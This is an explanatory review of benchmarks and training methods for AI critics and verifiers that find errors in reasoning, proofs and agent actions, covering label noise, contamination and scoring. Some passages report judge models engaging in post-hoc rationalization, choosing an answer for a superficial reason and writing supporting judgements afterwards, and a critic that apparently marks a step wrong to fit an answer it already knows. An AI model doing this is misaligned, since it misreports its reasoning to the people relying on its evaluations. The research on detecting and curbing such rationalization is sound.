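The table gives each model's average over the four ProcessBench sets. DeepCritic's published averages also cover PRM800K and MR-GSM8K, so the figures here use only its four ProcessBench scores. For the version trained with human labels, the average is (74.0 + 72.9 + 60.9 + 57.2) ÷ 4, or 66.3. The "before" column gives the base model's score when it was only prompted to act as a critic.

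| Critic | Base model | Labels | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL Tango | Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | Generated during training | – | 43.9 |
| Scalar scorer for comparison | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human step labels | 264,000 solutions | 19.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rollout | 4,500 critiques, 14,200 solutions | 32.7 | 61.9 |
| StepWiser | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rollout | Solutions to 40,000 problems | 32.6 | 61.9 |
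| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human step labels | 4,500 critiques, 40,700 solutions | 32.7 | 66.3 |
| RefCritic | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Outcome and repairs | About 10,000 critiques, then 900 updates | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| GenPRM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Rollout | 23,000 critiques | 61.3 | 75.2 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B instruct | Outcome | 3,200 solutions | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B thinking | Outcome | 3,200 solutions | 60.3 | 85.2 |

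The base model explains much of the critics' ranking. Every critic that scored above 70 started from a model that already scored above 60, and the two highest-scoring critics had the least training data. The table can't show which labels work best, because the base model, the amount of data and the training method change along with the labels.

The rows also come from different test set-ups, which can affect scores considerably. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, while the scores Yang and colleagues report for the same model average 52.4. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages are 5.1 and 19.6, respectively. Both gaps are larger than the 4.4 points between the two DeepCritic critics. Zheng and colleagues took the majority verdict of eight critiques from each open model. Yang and colleagues sampled one critique, and they rewrote the prompt because they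 found that the original led models to give a verdict without reasoning first. StepWiser's developers also seem to have divided the solutions differently.

Given the number of solutions in each set, DeepCritic's average also has a margin of error of roughly two points. A lead of one or two points could therefore be due to chance, even between critics tested in the same way.

### How much room ProcessBench has left

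OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024, and a TIPS critic with only four billion parameters reached 85.2 in 2026. Mistakes in the labels may account for a good part of the gap between these scores and 100. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems. The labels for about 476 of the 2,221 flawed solutions (21%) seem open to doubt, because it took five annotators to find three who agreed, and the other two had answered differently. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, a perfect critic would be marked right on about 95% of the flawed solutions and score about 97.

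A critic whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% may have become better at finding errors, or just better at predicting what the annotators who labeled the test data would object to, and the score doesn't show which. A critic that is stricter than the annotators, like the one in *LeanPRM*, loses points even when its objections are reasonable.

A critic's score can also rise because its training data included problems from the test. PRM800K shares some problems with ProcessBench, and Zheng and colleagues removed them from the training data of their own scorer. Yang and colleagues do not describe doing this for DeepCritic, and their results are consistent with a small benefit from the overlap. The critic trained on PRM800K beat the one trained on rollout labels by 7.0 points on the MATH set and by 3.3 to 3.7 points on the other three. But PRM800K consists entirely of MATH problems, so practice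 on similar problems could explain the larger lead on MATH just as well. If that lead had been 3.5 points, the critic's average across the four sets would have been about 0.9 points lower, so overlap probably explains little of its improvement.

Base models' exposure to ProcessBench is harder to rule out. The benchmark has been public since December 2024, so any model trained later could have seen its solutions and labels.

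### Grade-school solutions and planted errors

Results on MR-GSM8K show how much a critic's score can depend on the particular solutions in a test. The benchmark contains 2,999 human-annotated solutions to grade-school problems, and Yang and colleagues used the 1,418 whose problems come from the original GSM8K. RLHFlow-PRM-8B-Mistral, a scalar scorer trained on rollout labels, scored 66.6 on these but 50.9 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. GPT-4o's scores differed much less, at 69.7 and 72.1. Both tests use the same kind of problem, so differences in who wrote the solutions, or in how people divided them into steps and labelled them, must have affected the scorer a good deal.

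*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of fault a model can detect. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular fault, such as a redundant step, a circular argument, a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. There are eight kinds of fault, and a ninth category contains several correct solutions to the same problem. The test has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so perhaps one altered solution in twelve lacks the intended fault.

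The score combines how well a model identifies correct steps and incorrect ones, and random guessing gives 50. People scored 83.8. The best models in early 2025, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8, though o1-mini judged only 394 of the cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 overall, but it averaged 73.9 on false or contradictory statements and 50.4 on redundant steps, which is hardly better than guessing. ProcessBench doesn't count a redundant step as an error, so a critic trained to find first errors isn't trained to report one.

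Critics' rankings can reverse between PRMBench and ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 52.6 on PRMBench, slightly below the 54.4 of the RLHFlow scorer trained on Mistral data. In the DeepCritic experiments, however, it averaged 61.3 on ProcessBench, more than twice the scorer's 28.1. PRMBench's planted errors may suit the scorer better, or the small reasoning model may have struggled with the PRMBench prompt, which contained worked examples. PRMBench is also a less reliable test for critics trained on PRM800K, because they may have seen the solutions before the errors were added.

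Song and colleagues then had seven scorers choose among eight solutions to each problem from MATH and OlympiadBench. All seven chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, and these rates had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd scored only 47.0 on PRMBench but chose correctly 74.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 and chose correctly 73.4% of the time. Gadetsky and colleagues had found the same with ProcessBench scores. This is good evidence that a developer who only wants right answers can't use error-finding scores to pick a scorer. It is weaker evidence against the scores as measures of error-finding, since a choice counts as correct even if the chosen solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

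### Recent proofs and long reasoning

Hard2Verify comes closer to the work people want critics to do. It uses 80 problems from ten recent competitions, and 78.5% of its solutions answer open-ended questions, mostly requests for proofs. Pandit and colleagues put the figure for ProcessBench at 10.3%. A critic usually can't judge a solution to an open-ended question by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers. The annotators also marked a step wrong if it relied on a claim that the solution had not properly established.

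The same labels support three tasks: judging whether the whole solution is correct, judging every step, and locating the first error. All three scores use the ProcessBench formula.

| Model | Whole solution | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
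| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 22.8 | 16.0 |

Locating the first error was by far the hardest task for the stronger models. The two gpt-oss models judged whole solutions about equally well, but the larger one scored 15 points higher at locating errors. A critic can evidently tell that a proof is flawed without finding the error. The step-by-step prompt that had helped GPT-5 also raised the smaller model's score for locating errors from 45.3 to 57.8, so the original prompt was partly responsible for its low score. For a developer who wants to reject bad proofs, the first column of scores matters more than the last.

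Some models that scored high on ProcessBench scored much lower here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which approved almost every step, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Even ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models in the comparison, approved a step in which Gemini stated a general identity after showing only that it held for a single input.

Critics gained more from longer reasoning than from majority voting. When judging every step, gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Majority voting over as many as 16 quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B made little difference, although DeepCritic had gained 3.4 points from voting on easier material. Voting probably helped so little here because it only corrects mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, and a hurried critic tends to accept the same plausible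 gap in a proof every time.

The results date from October 2025, and current models probably do considerably better. With 200 solutions, small differences between models are also uncertain.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a test made from 1,236 examples of the long reasoning that reasoning models write before they answer. The examples cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens each. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per text. Annotators with graduate degrees then marked which sections contained an error, which were useful, and whether the model's attempts to check itself had worked.

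A critic has to list every section with an error, not just the first. The score is an ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score in early 2025, at 40.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2 overall, 29.6 on mathematics and 23.8 on code.

Reasoning models had no advantage on this test, and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o mini. This is surprising because on ProcessBench, o1-mini did far better than every other model that Zheng and colleagues tested. The results may differ because listing all the errors in a long text requires different abilities from finding the first error in a short solution, but the prompts also differed. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at critiquing its own reasoning than at critiquing other models' reasoning, which supports using a separate critic.

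DeltaBench's annotators judged about 68% of the self-checks in its texts useless. A critic therefore can't take a phrase such as "let me verify" as a sign that the generator has fixed its mistake. DeltaBench is less useful for measuring false alarms, because its developers used automatic checks to pick texts likely to contain errors.

### Agents that use tools

Unlike a wrong step in a calculation, some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone, such as sending the wrong email. *AgentProcessBench* tests critics on 1,000 records of agents answering questions, searching the web, calling software tools and serving customers. The records come from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks, and they contain 8,509 steps in total.

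Annotators labelled each step correct, wrong or neutral. A correct step moves the task forward. In a wrong step, the agent misreads a result, breaks a rule or does harm. The neutral label covers reasonable steps that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable. After a wrong step, all later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

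Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models. To check whether this influenced them, the researchers had a second group label 100 of the records without suggestions, and that group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. The suggestions may have had some influence, but the annotators did not just copy them, since their final labels matched each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps.

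The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 65.8% of the records. The second figure is plain accuracy, and a record without errors counts as a success if the critic reports none. A lenient critic therefore gets credit that it would mostly lose under the ProcessBench formula. This matters here because both the best closed model and the best open one called too many steps correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps.

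Step verdicts helped critics choose among eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a test of web research. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning chose a successful attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its verdicts on the steps. The figure fell to 50.9% when it judged each step independently, without carrying errors forward. These percentages fit a test of 53 questions, which would make the gain four questions and the drop seven.

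The labels can also be used to train a critic. Training with GRPO on 800 of the records, with step accuracy as the reward, raised accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task appears in five records, so unless the researchers kept all five on the same side of the split, some of that gain may come from tasks the critic saw in training.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

None of these scores depends on the critique's explanation of the error. Human readers found that some of a TIPS critic's correct verdicts came with wrong explanations. The explanation may matter more than the step number when a person or a generator is trying to repair a solution.

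The DeepCritic paper contains a complete critique that shows how far the two can come apart. The problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Since 256 = 5 × 51 + 1, the answer is 1. The generator answers 3, after these steps:

1. It plans to start from the remainders of smaller powers.
2. It correctly gives the remainders of 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ as 1, 2, 4 and 3.
3. It claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This is false, because 1 × 2 = 2, while 2² leaves 4.
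4. It multiplies several pairs of remainders and makes more mistakes. It gives the remainder of 2⁵ as 3 when it should be 2, and that of 2⁷ as 4 when it should be 3.
5. It notes that 2⁴ leaves 1, so (2⁴)² also leaves 1, but then multiplies by 3 and answers 3.

DeepCritic marks step 4 as the first error. Step 4 does contain errors, so someone who read only the verdict might well accept it. But the critique treats the step as correct up to 2⁷, and so misses the plainest mistakes, the two wrong remainders. It objects instead that the step gives the remainder of 2⁸ as 3. This objection has some basis, because a muddled remark in step 4 mentions 2⁸ and a remainder of 3, but the generator states that result clearly only in step 5.

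The critic does worse on step 3, where it repeats the false rule, checks a few products that don't test it, and judges it correct. It also wrongly attributes to step 3 a remainder of 3 for 2⁸. A strict grader could put the first error at step 3, which would make even the critic's verdict wrong.

By this point, the critic has worked out that the answer should be 1. It may have found that the final answer was wrong and then looked for a step to mark as wrong. If the label for this solution is 4, training would reward the whole critique, including its false claims.

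### Supervising the judgements behind a verdict

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured a similar problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. Their models first list criteria for the case. They then decide which response is better on each criterion, or whether the two are tied, and finally choose a response.

If the reward depends only on the final choice, a model can choose a response for a superficial reason, such as its length, and then write judgements that support that choice. Chen and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization. Their method, STEP-GRM, adds two signals to the reward for the final choice.

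The first concerns which criteria to use. After the model has written an evaluation, the researchers show it a good reference list of criteria and compute the probability it then gives each token it wrote. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the reference towards these, with most weight on tokens that the reference makes more likely. The weight is σ(5 × log ratio), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reference raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the weight is 0.88. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the weight is 0.03.

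The second signal comes from a separate 4B model that Chen and colleagues trained and froze beforehand. It is given the two responses and one criterion, but not the final choice or the other judgements, and decides which response is better on that criterion. The reward is the share of criteria on which the two models agree. Suppose the judge being trained prefers response A on all four criteria, while the frozen model answers A, A, B and tie. The judge then gets 0.5 for this part, even if A is the right final choice.

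They tested the 4B judge against human feedback on pairs of responses:

| Training | Final choice correct | Criteria match human ones | Judgements on matched criteria correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for the final choice | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the frozen model | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM without the reference criteria | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
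| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final choice improved the choices but worsened the judgements behind them. Each added signal mainly improved what it was meant to improve, which makes the explanation more convincing. The figures for criteria and judgements are less reliable than the accuracy of the final choice, because another language model organised the human feedback and compared the evaluations with it. The drop in the second row also doesn't prove that the model chose first and justified its choice afterwards, since unrewarded judgements could get worse for other reasons.

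The result applies most directly to critics like those in TIPS, which receive no separate reward for their step labels. Fan and colleagues saw a similar decline in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The result applies less well to critics rewarded for locating the first error, because they must already judge several steps correctly to find it. Human step labels also provide much of what the frozen model provides, since they give an independent answer for each part of the evaluation.

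Neither safeguard tests the explanation. The frozen model checks which response a judge preferred on a criterion, but not why. The same kind of check on the 2⁸ problem would confirm that step 4 is wrong but would not catch the mistaken explanation of the error.

### Checking that the reported faults exist

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a method that does check the explanation. Its verifier reads a proof, lists any faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The developers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write and refine solutions, and had experts score a sample of the solutions. At first, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts' score, provided that its output followed the required format.

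Experts also rated a set of the verifier's analyses, judging whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. The developers used these ratings to train the second checker with reinforcement learning. The verifier's reward then became:

reward = format × closeness of the score × rating of the analysis

Suppose the experts and the verifier both give a proof 0.5. If the second checker finds that the reported faults are real and justify the score, the reward is 1. The reward is 0 if it finds that the faults are imaginary and rates the analysis 0, even though the verifier's score is right. Under the earlier scheme, both analyses would have received a reward of 1.

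The reported higher ratings came from the second checker itself. An expert review of analyses from before and after the change would be much stronger evidence, but the paper does not report one.

The developers argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and they used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote several analyses of each proof, and the second checker voted several times on every analysis that reported a fault. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received 1. The developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks found that they agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure can still pass a flawed proof if every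 analysis misses the same flaw.

The proof-writing model also received a reward for assessing its own work honestly. Proof quality made up 76% of the total reward and self-assessment quality 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could therefore receive up to 0.24 if it identified the proof's faults accurately, but would receive nothing if it rated the proof as perfect.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Human experts marked the proofs. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising until a proof passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. These results show that a verifier trained this way can support very good proof-writing. The paper does not compare the system with one trained without the second checker, so we can't tell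 from these results how much that checker contributed.

The method judges whole proofs and has no labels for individual steps, but it would not be hard to adapt. A second checker could read a step, a critique and a verdict, and rate whether the step contains the error the critique describes. In the problem about 2⁸, it would only have to compare the critique with the claims about 2⁵ and 2⁷ in step 4.
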